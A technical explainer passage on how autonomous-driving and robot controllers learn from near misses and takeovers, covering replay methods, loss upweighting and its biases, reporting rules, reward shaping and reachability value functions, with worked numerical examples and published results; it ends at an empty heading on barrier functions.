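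Replays can mislead because other people's recorded behaviour depended on the takeover. Suppose a safety driver slows down, and a cyclist sees this and crosses in front of the car. If the replay moves the cyclist along the same path while the controller keeps its speed, the car hits the cyclist, but the real cyclist might have waited. Simulating road users who react avoids this error, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts people. Keeping only consistent failures also misses serious faults, such as a controller overlooking a pedestrian in one replay out of five.

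### Learning from takeovers

Takeovers show how to get out of danger, which ordinary demonstrations rarely do, and they begin in situations that the controller got into. But there are few of them, so a network can easily memorize the individual cases without learning how to recover in general.

DTCCL, the method tested on the buses, creates variants of each takeover. To make a safe variant, it shifts the bus slightly or removes road users who don't affect it, and checks that the result is still safe. To make an unsafe one, it may insert a slow vehicle ahead or move the bus onto a collision course. The network represents every scene as a list of numbers, and training makes the original's list resemble the safe variant's more than the unsafe one's. If s₊ and s₋ are these two similarities, the training penalty is

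−log [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ))],

where τ controls how sharply the penalty responds to the difference. The network also learns to imitate the safety driver's corrections, but only in the original and safe scenes.

Yang and colleagues tested the planners in simulation on more than 2,500 situations from past takeovers. Higher is better in every column:

| Training | Overall score | Collision score | TTC score | Progress |
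|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 44.6 | 94.6 | 42.9 | 41.1 |
| Imitating takeovers | 51.5 | 94.5 | 60.0 | 44.5 |
| Imitating takeovers and safe variants | 51.2 | 94.1 | 60.7 | 37.7 |
| DTCCL | 69.7 | 96.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 |

Simply imitating the takeovers raised the TTC score by 17 points without improving the collision score, so near misses and crashes again changed separately. DTCCL improved both scores. The bus also made much more progress, so it didn't become safer by standing still. In one example, the original planner drove towards a red light that its sensors had correctly detected, while the retrained planner stopped.

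The paper's headline improvement of 48.6% doesn't match these scores. DTCCL's overall score is 56% higher than the original planner's and 35% higher than the score of the planner that only imitated takeovers. The paper doesn't state whether the test situations include the 756 training cases, which would make the test easier.

*TakeAD* (2025) collects takeovers repeatedly, because a retrained controller makes new mistakes. In each of five rounds, an expert corrects the latest version. The controller then learns to imitate the expert in the original demonstrations and all takeovers collected so far (DAgger). A further step trains it on only the newest takeovers to prefer the expert's driving to its own. The five rounds produced 8,596, 6,106, 5,799, 6,395 and 6,078 samples. The number fell by 29% after the first round and then hardly changed, but without the distance driven, these counts don't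 show whether takeovers became rarer.

### Public collections

Researchers outside the companies have few such records. For *SAVeD*, Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) searched more than 300,000 social media videos on YouTube, BiliBili and Douyin for events involving cars with driver-assistance systems, and kept 2,119. These show 1,040 crashes, 602 near misses and 477 other cases in which a person took over after the system made an error. For crashes and near misses, the annotations cover up to 27 kinds of information, including the weather, who was at fault and when evasive action began.

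The clips can help train software to recognise dangerous situations, but they can't show how common such situations are. SAVeD has about 0.6 near misses per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study, because people upload the clips they think are worth watching. Nobody knows how far the cars drove without incident. Zhai and colleagues also count an event as a near miss only if the assisted car took evasive action, which leaves out dangers the car did not detect.

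The videos don't contain the controller's plan either. The annotators inferred whether the assistance system was on from clues such as the driver's hands, the subtitles and the model of car. The researchers calculated time to collision from distances estimated with a single camera, so small differences in it between clips may be measurement errors.

### Why companies keep their records

The companies have much better data, and their employees see the benefits of sharing it. Employees interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2023 said it was wasteful for many companies to drive test cars around the same streets. They thought the technical and legal obstacles to sharing were real but could be overcome. The greater obstacle was that a collection of close calls reveals how a company finds and fixes its controller's weaknesses. Such a collection also takes a lot of work to assemble, and sharing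 it can be contentious even between departments of one company.

None of the twelve participants used safety-critical data from other organisations to design their own vehicles. One said that even the biggest companies "still only have their data". The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their professional networks, but it includes both traditional carmakers and specialist firms.

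Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies share dangerous situations as simulator scenarios, without revealing the software that handled them. A rival could then test its own controller in the same situation. This would spread knowledge of particular hazards, but calculating a near-miss rate would also require the distance driven. Universities could act as intermediaries, much as NASA does for pilots' reports.

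### What the law requires

American federal rules, mainly a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, require companies to report crashes but not near misses. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* described plans to make the order permanent before it expired in April 2026. A 2026 filing by the agency, reproduced on omb.report, still describes a duty to report crashes in which the automated system was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. That window prevents companies from leaving out crashes in which the system switched itself off just before impact.

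Since June 2025, companies have had five days to file a report, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised the 2025 version of the program for doing too little about companies that underreport crashes.

European rules put more emphasis on recording. Sandhaus and colleagues report that highly automated vehicles must have event data recorders, but the recorders don't store the detailed location, path or context needed to reconstruct a close call. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to log emergency manoeuvres and requests for the driver to take over. A log in the car can help an investigator after a crash, but it doesn't give regulators a count of near misses.

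California goes further, with rules adopted in April 2026 that require data on hard braking, system failures, immobilised vehicles and miles driven, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others later, and the requirements vary by type of permit. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying to deploy cars commercially must submit the braking events from the previous 12 months of automated driving on public roads, along with its test mileage, so regulators can calculate the rate of braking events per mile.

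The minimum test distance for an ordinary car is 50,000 miles, or about 80,000 kilometres. At the earlier example's rate of 100 close calls per million kilometres, a test of that length would include only about eight, too few to compare two companies reliably.

The new rules replace California's "disengagement" reports, which covered every switch out of automated mode, even routine or precautionary ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. This change removes many irrelevant events, but it may also exclude takeovers in which the controller worked as designed but chose a dangerous path.

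The department also dropped a proposal to require companies to explain the cause of each braking event and what they did about it, because this would be burdensome. It can still ask about particular incidents. Without the causes, a count of braking events doesn't distinguish an excellent response to a child running into the road from a late response to stopped traffic.

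## Giving near-miss data more weight in training

Even a good archive of near misses is tiny compared with the ordinary driving data a controller learns from. If a million training examples include 1,000 near misses and every example counts equally, near misses make up only 0.1% of the training. Giving near misses more weight can teach a controller to get out of danger, but it can also teach the controller to brake when there is no danger.

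### Why rare events teach so little

Each training step moves the parameters along the gradient, the direction that improves the result fastest. When dangerous samples are extremely rare and each traffic scene involves a vast number of variables, the estimated gradient contains a lot of noise and little information about danger. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity."

Their theorem compares two averages over the same samples. One includes each sample's contribution Y, and the other replaces the contributions of ordinary samples with zero. If the ordinary contributions cancel out on average, both averages are correct estimates of the gradient μ. Their variances per sample are:

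- all samples: E[Y²] − μ²
- dangerous samples only: E[Y² · D] − μ²

Here D is 1 for a dangerous sample and 0 for an ordinary one. If a fraction p of samples are dangerous, and the size of a contribution doesn't depend on whether the sample is dangerous, then E[Y² · D] = p · E[Y²]. The second variance is then at most p times the first.

For example, suppose one sample in a million is dangerous and contributes 1 to the gradient, while each ordinary sample contributes +1 or −1 at random. The true gradient is one millionth. With 100 million samples, the ordinary contributions leave a typical error of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the gradient itself. If those contributions are set to zero, the only remaining error comes from the number of dangerous samples, which is about 100, give or take 10, so the typical error is 10% of the gradient.

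Filtering doesn't create dangerous samples, though. A million samples would include about one dangerous sample, and an estimate based on it would still be almost useless. Developers also need recordings or simulations that supply more dangerous samples.

Liu and Feng illustrate the first assumption with the training of simulated attackers, for which ordinary driving usually contains no information. But a controller has to drive normally most of the time. If it has learned ordinary driving as well as it can, the contributions from ordinary driving cancel out, but only until the next training step changes the network. They would then pull the network back towards normal driving, and developers who have discarded them lose this protection. The assumption about size is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Errors on ordinary driving shrink later, and the advantage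 of filtering probably shrinks with them.

### Larger weights and more frequent sampling

The simplest form of upweighting multiplies the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on each near miss by a weight w. If near misses are a share q of the examples and all examples have similar losses, their share of the total loss becomes wq/(wq + 1 − q). For q = 0.1% and w = 100, that is 0.1/1.099, or about 9%.

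The price is a noisier gradient, because a few examples now carry much of the weight. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same noise. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, if all contributions vary equally. For a million examples that include 1,000 near misses:

| Weight of a near miss | Near misses' share of the loss | Effective sample size |
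|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 926,000 |
| 100 | 9% | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4,000 |

Giving near misses a weight of 100 reduces the effective sample size to 11% of its original value. That reduction may be acceptable if the near misses contain most of what the controller still has to learn.

Weights also make training uneven, because the algorithm works through the data in small batches. About 77% of random batches of 256 examples would contain no near miss. In a batch with one near miss, that example would carry 28% of the weight. Resampling makes the training steps steadier without changing the average gradient. It draws near misses more often, so that each batch contains about 23 of them. But the network then trains on each near miss 100 times as often as on an ordinary example, and may memorise the 1,000 recorded cases instead of learning how to handle similar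 ones.

Liu and Feng consider rebalancing methods inadequate for the rarest events. In perception, these methods usually work for imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, but the imbalance for safety-critical cases often exceeds a million to 1.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm often stores past experiences in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Prioritised replay, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2015, draws surprising experiences more often. Let δ be the gap between the return the network predicted for an experience and a better estimate made afterwards. The probability of drawing the experience is proportional to |δ|^α, where α sets how strongly δ affects the draw. Suppose a buffer holds 999 experiences with a δ of 0.1 and one narrow escape with a δ of 5. With α at 1, the escape accounts for 4.8% of the draws, compared with 0.1% under uniform sampling.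 *Adaptive enhancements of autonomous lane keeping via advanced PER-TD3 framework* applies prioritised replay to keeping a car in its lane.

How much an outcome surprises the network is a poor measure of how dangerous it was. A near miss gets a low priority if the network predicted its outcome correctly, while a random sensor glitch can keep a high priority however often the network trains on it. Developers can instead base the priority on the smallest margin, but they then have to choose a measure of margin that suits the situation.

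Dense learning, which Feng and colleagues used to train simulated attackers, removes the uneventful states from an episode. This also brings decisions closer to their consequences. Suppose a car makes risky decisions at steps 100 and 290 of a drive, and then crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning carries the penalty back through the 190 steps between the two decisions. With a common discount of 1% per step, only 15% of the penalty reaches the earlier decision. If those steps are removed and the discount applies only to the steps that remain, 99% reaches it.

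The result depends on the rule for choosing critical states. Suppose the rule keeps only states with a low time to collision (TTC). When a car begins to follow too closely at the same speed as the car ahead, TTC is infinite, so the rule will delete that moment. The controller would then learn only from the emergency that followed.

### Why reweighted controllers brake too often

Suppose that 1% of cars that drift towards the line from the next lane go on to cut in dangerously, and that developers give these dangerous cases a weight of 100. For every 100 drifting cars, the one cut-in counts 100 times and the 99 harmless cases count once each, so cut-ins make up 100/199, or about 50%, of the weighted data. A controller that learns these data well will act as if half of drifting cars were about to cut in.

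In general, the weight multiplies the odds. A weight of 100 turns a probability of 0.1% into 9%, and one of 10% into 92%.

Whether the controller should brake depends on how much worse a collision is than a needless hard stop. If a collision is 50 times as bad, braking is worthwhile when the probability of a collision is above 2%. At the true probability of 1%, the controller should keep driving and monitor the other car. The reweighted controller brakes for all 100 drifting cars, and those stops together are twice as bad as the one collision they prevent. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad, braking at 1% is right, but a controller that used the true probability and this ratio would brake without any reweighting.

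A weight can also reflect how bad each kind of error is. If the loss penalises missed dangers and needless stops equally, a weight of 100 on the dangerous cases makes a missed danger count 100 times as much as a needless stop. Developers may well want that, but they should check that the reward doesn't already include a large penalty for crashes, or the same harm will be counted twice.

The bias arises because developers chose the examples by how they ended. If every drifting car gets a weight of 100, whether or not it cut in, the network still trains far more on drifting cars, but cut-ins remain 1% of those cases. An archive of near misses needs the same correction. For each close call, developers can add harmless episodes that began in the same way, in the proportions in which they occur on the road.

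### When to correct the weights

Developers can also sample dangerous cases more often and scale down each one's contribution by its likelihood ratio, as in rare-event simulation. This is the right choice when a network has to learn a real-world probability, such as the chance that a drifting car cuts in. The extra samples make the estimate more precise, and the scaling prevents them from biasing it.

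The correction is the wrong choice when developers want to change what the controller is good at, because on average it restores the original objective exactly. Near misses then count for only 0.1% of the loss again. A driving system can use corrected weights for the part that predicts other road users and uncorrected weights for the part that practises emergency manoeuvres.

Prioritised replay can correct for the extra draws fully, partly or not at all. It multiplies each experience's contribution by (1/(N·P))^β, where N is the number of stored experiences and P is the probability of drawing that experience. With β at 1, the narrow escape in the earlier example gets a weight of 0.02, which fully cancels its extra draws. With β at 0, there is no correction.

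Uncorrected weights also sometimes have little lasting effect. If a network is flexible enough to fit every training example perfectly, the same parameters minimise the loss whatever the weights are, so the weights mainly influence which examples the network learns first.

### What to copy from a near miss

A near miss often contains both an error and a recovery, and a weight on the whole episode strengthens both. Suppose a car passes a parked van without slowing down, a child runs out from behind it, and the car brakes just in time. The chance of avoiding a crash might develop like this:

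| Moment | Chance of avoiding a crash | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the van | 99.9% | | |
| Passing it without slowing | 95% | −4.9 points | The controller's error |
| The child runs out | 60% | −35 points | Someone else's action |
| Full braking | 98% | +38 points | The controller's recovery |

Reinforcement learning can separate these using the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the controller's average choice in the same state. Passing the van at full speed has a negative advantage and braking has a positive one. The child's action doesn't count for or against the controller.

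Imitation learning can use the same numbers. One method weights each example by e^(A/λ), where A is the advantage and λ controls how sharply the weights differ. With λ = 0.1, the error gets a weight of 0.6 and the braking a weight of 45. The weights are only as accurate as the estimated chances, which are least reliable in rare situations because the network has the least experience there.

A cruder approach is to copy only the part of the episode after evasive action begins. A controller trained this way may become very good at emergency stops but keep needing them because it still passes vans at full speed. To prevent that, someone has to replace the earlier error with a better action, such as slowing down before the van.

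Takeovers make the separation easier because an expert performs the recovery. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, let the controller call for a takeover itself. Several networks predict what will happen over the next few steps. The predicted safety cost ĉ and the networks' uncertainty σ̂ are combined into a signal that the researchers call fear:

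F = β·ĉ + (1 − β)·σ̂.

If fear exceeds a threshold, a person or a backup controller takes over, and the learned controller later imitates what they did. The threshold is lower in unfamiliar situations, which the system detects from errors in its recent predictions. For example, a fear of 0.4 might not trigger a takeover on a familiar road, where the threshold is 0.5, but might trigger one at an unfamiliar junction, where the threshold is 0.3.

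This method selects moments by predicted danger, so it can collect corrections before the situation becomes a near miss. Hu and colleagues warn that too much fear makes driving too cautious, while too little risks catastrophic failure. The signal can also miss a danger when all the networks make the same confident mistake.

Developers can use the error as a negative example, which trains the network to make that action less likely but gives no information about what to do instead. Suppose a controller faces a stopped lorry and would continue with a probability of 60%, brake with 20% and swerve into oncoming traffic with 20%. If training reduces the probability of continuing to 20%, the probabilities of braking and swerving can each rise to 40%, doubling the risk of swerving into oncoming traffic. Pairing the bad action with a good one, as methods that learn from takeovers can do, avoids this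 problem.

### Closeness to failure and criticality

Closeness to failure isn't the only basis for giving a state more weight. Another is criticality, which measures how much the choice of action matters. One definition is the value of the best action minus the average value of all available actions. The two measures disagree in important cases:

| Situation | Close to failure? | Does the next action matter? |
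|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out 3 metres ahead of a car at 10 m/s | Yes | Not for avoiding the collision |
| A pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead | Yes | Very much |
| A car is about to overtake, with a lorry approaching 300 metres away | No | Very much |
| A car is alone on a straight road | No | Hardly |

Weighting by closeness gives a high weight to the collision at 3 metres, which braking can't prevent, and a low weight to the decision to overtake. Criticality does better in both cases, but it requires an estimate of what would happen after actions that the controller didn't take. It also depends on how the reward is defined, so if the reward includes arriving on time, missing a motorway exit can be highly critical without being dangerous.

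*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) combines the two ideas. Guan and Li object to fine-tuning on whole dangerous scenarios, because a scenario may contain states that the controller already handles and others from which no controller could recover. Their method changes the controller only in the states between these extremes.

A car is 20 metres from a wall, with no room to swerve. Its controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, although the car could brake at 8. Up to 14.1 metres per second, the controller stops in time and needs no change. Above 17.9 metres per second, the car would crash even with full braking. Between these speeds, the controller would crash, but one that braked harder could stop in time.

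At 16 metres per second, the edited controller could brake fully for the first 9.3 metres. This would slow the car to 10.3 metres per second, at which point the correction would switch off and the original braking could stop the car just before the wall.

To find these states, the method starts with the set of all currently safe states. It removes those from which the original controller's next action leads out of the set, and repeats this until there are none left to remove. The remaining states form the feasible set, from which the original controller stays safe indefinitely. A second network learns corrections for states outside this set. A state scores βᵗ if the corrected controller returns it to the feasible set in t steps without a failure, and zero if it never does. With β at 0.9, a return in 3 steps scores 0.73 and a return in 10 steps scores 0.35, so training favours quick recoveries.

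Guan and Li report 48% fewer safety incidents than with the original controller, and largely unchanged driving performance, in closed-loop simulations of 1,708 nuPlan scenarios based on recorded city driving. The original network's parameters remain fixed, and the corrections apply only when a gate opens, which limits how much they can worsen ordinary driving.

The mathematical safety guarantee is weaker in practice. It assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, but other drivers are unpredictable. Neural networks also only approximate the feasible set and the recovery score. If they misclassify a dangerous state as feasible, the gate stays closed when the controller most needs correcting.

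### Training on crashes and near misses together

Near misses are useful even to developers who have plenty of crashes. Suppose a controller meets 1,000 dangerous situations and brakes in 900 of them:

| | Braked | Didn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 90 | 80 |
| Near misses | 810 | 20 |

The car was braking in 90 of the 170 crashes, so a network trained only to avoid whatever preceded a crash could learn to brake less. Including the near misses corrects this, because the car avoided a crash in 90% of the cases where it braked and only 20% of the cases where it didn't. Some reinforcement learning methods account for how often the controller chose each action, but a fixed collection of crashes doesn't contain that information.

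University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* announces a 2026 *Nature Communications* study in which researchers trained a driving controller on simulated crashes and near misses together. They report a 90% improvement in the car's safety performance at Mcity, the university's test facility. A code release from the university's traffic laboratory, *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024), suggests that the method was dense learning.

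Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls the obstacle a "seesaw problem". Developers find a fault and train the controller on variations of it, but later another side of the same fault or a new fault appears. They could design a new network, but the university considers that too slow and expensive, so the remaining option is to change the training data.

Gradients show when fixing one fault will make a controller worse in another situation. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on the fault that developers are fixing, and g₂ the gradient of the loss in the other situation. A small training step of size η against g₁ changes the other loss by about −η(g₁ · g₂). The step therefore lowers that loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

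Near misses may help because they show which skills the controller is closest to losing. A controller that passes cyclists with 30 centimetres to spare may crash if it gets slightly worse, whereas one that passes them with 3 metres to spare would not. Training on crashes alone provides no data on these narrow successes, so the loss does not penalise the network for getting worse at them.

It's unclear from the 90% figure how much the near misses contributed. In its announcement, University of Michigan Engineering doesn't give the baseline or the results of training on other data, and it describes the gain as "up to 90%" in a picture caption. If the baseline is the controller before the extra training, crashes alone might have produced most of the improvement. To isolate the effect of near misses, researchers would have to train the same controller on crashes alone, near misses alone and both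 together, with the same amount of data each time.

The right mixture of near misses and crashes is also unclear. The announcement's summary recommends concentrating on near misses "rather than crashes", while Liu attributes the gain to using both. He also reports that near misses were a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests. If developers combined them in those proportions, crashes would make up about 0.1% of the new training set and might need more weight too.

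### Common, rare and generated scenes

*World Engine* (2026) compares training data in much more detail. Its base controller plans a path from camera images and learned by imitating human drivers in about 50,000 nuPlan scenes. The researchers then ran its plans against the recorded traffic and selected 5,340 scenes in which it would have collided or left the road. They rebuilt these as realistic simulations, varied the behaviour of the other vehicles and let the controller drive. They kept moments of failure or near failure from these runs, and used 31,508 generated frames to train the controller further by reinforcement learning.

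To protect the controller's ordinary driving, the training data also include normal recordings, and the controller loses reward if its behaviour moves too far from the original.

The test used 288 other scenes in which such controllers were likely to fail. A run succeeded if the car got through four seconds without colliding or leaving the road. Progress and the overall driving score come from the same runs, while the score on common scenes compares planned paths with recorded traffic. Higher is better in every column:

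| Further training | Success, rare scenes | Progress, rare scenes | Driving score, rare scenes | Score, common scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 | 85.6 |
| Imitation of rare recordings | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 | 87.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on: | | | | |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 | 87.7 |
| Rare recordings | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 | 88.5 |
| Generated replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 | 82.6 |
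| Interactive runs, without varied traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 | 88.5 |
| Interactive runs, with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 | 89.0 |

Concentrating on rare recordings barely changed the success rate, but in a test without interaction it raised the score for planned paths in rare scenes from 47.1 to 59.2. That test compares plans with recordings, which don't change when the controller makes a small error, so the controller never has to deal with the consequences. Developers who rely on such a test could therefore mistake upweighting for a large safety improvement.

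Further training on common recordings lowered the success rate by about four points. This suggests that the later gains came from the choice of data, not from extra training. It also makes it less likely that the full method did well only because the test scenes were difficult for earlier controllers.

A controller can have a good success rate and still be too cautious. The generated replays raised the success rate to 87.2%, but progress fell by almost a third and the score on common scenes dropped. The full method's success rate was less than two points higher, a difference of about five scenes that could easily be chance. Its main advantage was that the car kept moving. Adding varied traffic to the interactive runs raised success by 11 points but also lowered progress by 9.

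None of these versions isolates the value of near misses. The researchers chose scenes that had led to failures, then kept both failures and near failures from the new runs. The results support training on difficult situations that react to the controller's actions, but they don't show how many of those situations should end without a crash.

*World Engine* also compares this training with collecting more data. A controller pre-trained on 50,000 scenes and then given the extra training did better than one only pre-trained on 103,000. Matching it with more recordings alone would require an estimated tenfold increase, roughly, but this estimate is much less certain because it extends the observed trend far beyond 103,000 scenes.

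The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. They mixed a million generated clips with five million ordinary ones, so the generated clips made up a sixth of the total. In simulation, the changes compared with the original system were:

| Test | Cases | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles cutting in | 643 | −45.5% |
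| Low TTC in the same cases | 643 | −13.4% |
| Collisions at intersections | 1,206 rare interactions | −24.1% |
| Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 1,206 rare interactions | −15.8% |
| Collisions with moving objects in common scenes | 10,986 | −13.2% |
| Collisions with stationary objects in common scenes | 10,986 | −20.0% |

Collisions with vehicles cutting in fell more than three times as much as low-TTC events, possibly because some former crashes became near misses. The reductions in common scenes are encouraging because training on dangerous scenes often makes ordinary driving worse. For instance, when Rempe and colleagues tuned a planner on generated adversarial scenes, its collision rate in ordinary scenes rose.

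The road test adds little statistical evidence. The retrained system drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a takeover, while the original needed one takeover when it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane. If both systems truly needed one takeover per 200 kilometres on average, the retrained one would still have had a 37% chance of needing none. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without a takeover are compatible with a rate as high as one every 67 kilometres.

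All of these results come from a single round of retraining. Several rounds tended to destabilize the smaller nuPlan controller, which has 58 million parameters. The researchers suspect that the network was too small to absorb new corrections without disturbing what it had already learned, which would be another form of the seesaw. Larger networks or stronger limits on each change might prevent this, but the researchers leave this open. The method also can't find dangers that never appear in the recordings, so giving more weight to known close calls won't prepare a controller for every danger.

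## Using distance to failure in rewards and safety functions

Upweighting changes which examples a controller learns from. Developers can also change its goal by making the reward depend on how close it comes to failure.

A collision penalty gives the learning algorithm no information until a collision happens. Suppose a robot passes a post 1,000 times in training, at clearances between 5 and 80 centimetres, and never touches it. Under a collision penalty, all 1,000 passes earn the same reward. If the reward also falls as clearance shrinks, the algorithm can learn from every pass to steer wider, without damaging the robot or the post.

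### How a clearance penalty can change the best route

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each unit it travels. One route to its destination is 10 units long and spends two time steps 0.5 metres from a shelf. A detour is 14 units long and stays more than a metre from everything. The developers add a penalty of λ(1 − d) for every time step in which the robot's clearance d is less than 1 metre. The robot now loses 10 + 2 × 0.5λ = 10 + λ points on the short route and 14 on the detour, so the detour is better once λ exceeds 4.

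The detour is better only if the short route is risky enough. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points and the short route has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the expected crash penalty is 0.001 points. This brings the short route's total expected penalty to 10.001 points, so a robot that takes the detour loses almost 4 points more per trip than it needs to. With λ at 5, the robot would take the detour every time. More training wouldn't help, because the detour is the best route under that reward.

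The penalty can also be too small. If the chance of a crash were 1%, the expected crash cost would be 10 points and the detour would be the right choice. But if the developers had replaced the collision penalty with a clearance penalty and set λ to 1, the short route would appear to cost only 11 points. To match the real risk at the same clearance, λ would have to be 0.001 for a shelf and 10 for a person who might step sideways, so no single λ suits both.

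A penalty for each time step also favours speed. At twice the speed, the robot spends one step near the shelf instead of two and receives half the penalty, although passing faster is usually more dangerous. Developers can avoid this by making the penalty grow with speed, or by basing it only on the smallest clearance in the episode.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) how to add a graded signal without changing which behaviour is best. The developers choose a function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number for each state. When the robot moves from state x to state x′, they add

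F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

to its reward, where γ is the discount, the factor by which each later step counts for less. Over a whole episode, almost everything cancels. The robot gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted total is −Φ(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the robot does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

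In the route example, let Φ be −λ(1 − d) within a metre of an obstacle and zero elsewhere, with γ at 1. On the short route, the robot receives:

| Move | Clearance penalty | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Comes within 0.5 m of the shelf | −0.5λ | −0.5λ |
| Stays at 0.5 m | −0.5λ | 0 |
| Moves clear | 0 | +0.5λ |
| Total | −λ | 0 |

The total penalty is therefore 10 for the short route and 14 for the detour, whatever λ is. The robot still gets an immediate signal when it approaches the shelf, which may speed up learning.

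For the same reason, shaping can't make the best policy more cautious than the rest of the reward justifies. If people dislike robots passing at half a metre, the developers have to penalize such passes in the rest of the reward.

If the developers don't set the final potential to zero, a robot that ends a delivery 0.3 metres from a door loses 0.7λ for arriving, and with a large λ it may do better by never arriving. Setting the final potential to zero gives back the lost reward. A crash that ends the episode also gives the robot back only the reward it lost on the way in, and the collision penalty still applies.

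### Intrinsic fear

Distance is only a rough guide to danger, so a controller could instead learn from experience which states tend to precede a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues proposed an early method for this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). The "curse" is that a controller that learns to avoid a catastrophe stops encountering it, gradually forgets what it learned, and repeats the mistake.

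Their method stores the states that occurred within a set number of steps before each catastrophe. A second network learns to predict the probability, p(x), that a state x belongs to this group. The learning algorithm subtracts λ·p(x′) from the estimated value of any action that leads to state x′.

An accurate predictor would hardly penalise the short route past the shelf, because passing it at 0.5 metres almost never leads to a crash. But Lipton and colleagues trained the predictor on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, which inflates its predicted probabilities as upweighting does.

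Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty can change which behaviour is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the reward the controller can lose as a result, assuming a good policy seldom enters the dangerous states. A racing controller that spends much of each lap near the edge of the track would violate that assumption.

### Learning the smallest future margin

Adding up penalties is a poor way to measure danger. With a penalty of λ(1 − d) per step, ten steps at 0.9 metres add up to the same penalty as one step at zero, which is a collision. The reachability value V avoids this problem because it depends only on the smallest future margin, assuming the best possible actions.

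An algorithm can learn V one step at a time. If g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on are the margins from now on, then

min(g₀, g₁, g₂, …) = min(g₀, min(g₁, g₂, …)).

The next action can't change the present margin, so the best the machine can do is choose the action that leads to the state with the highest V. This gives the safety Bellman equation, which *CrossSafe* (2026), a study of safety filters for different robot bodies, states in the form

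V(x) = min{g(x), max over actions u of V(x′)}.

Suppose a robot has a margin of 3 metres. If it turns left, its next margins are 2, 0.5 and 4 metres, and if it turns right, they are 1, 1 and 1. A robot that maximises the sum of these margins would turn left (6.5 against 3), while one that maximises the smallest margin would turn right (1 against 0.5). V is the smaller of the current margin and the best minimum over the two turns, which is min{3, 1} = 1 metre.

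The equation has too many solutions to learn from directly. If a robot stands still with a margin of 2 metres, the equation becomes V = min{2, V}, which is true of every number up to 2. A network that starts with an estimate of −100 would therefore never correct it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discounted version:

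V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ·min{g(x), max over u of V(x′)}.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. For the stationary robot, the only solution is now 2, and each update multiplies the error by γ. With γ at 0.9, an initial estimate of −100 is within a metre of the correct value after 44 updates.

The discount also distorts V, always making the state look safer than it is, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the smallest margin from now on. Suppose a walking robot has a margin of 1 while upright and −1 after a fall. If it is certain to fall in k steps, its discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ at 0.9, this value is positive, so the robot appears safe, if the fall is at least 7 steps away. With γ at 0.99, the fall must be at least 69 steps away for the robot to appear safe.

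Developers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of V and proposes one that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place.

### How well networks learn it

Learning one step at a time is slow because each update carries information about a fall to only the preceding time step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead updates each estimate with the worst margin observed over a random number of steps, about 100 on average, and usually with the network's estimate for the final state too. The network learns to predict what a given controller will do, so V measures whether that controller will fail, not whether a perfect one could avoid failure.

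They tested both methods on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. These are the shares of states leading to a failure that the network wrongly scored as safe:

| Test | One-step learning | Multi-step learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, avoiding thrown balls | 60% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, avoiding thrown balls | 72% | 31% |

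Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to slow learning. The discount factor may also have contributed, since the one-step method ended training with γ at 0.99. On the real robot, even the better method missed a fifth to almost a third of the dangerous states. The researchers suspect noisy sensors in the balance test, where looking about two steps ahead worked slightly better than looking 100 ahead.

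### Barrier functions and safety filters

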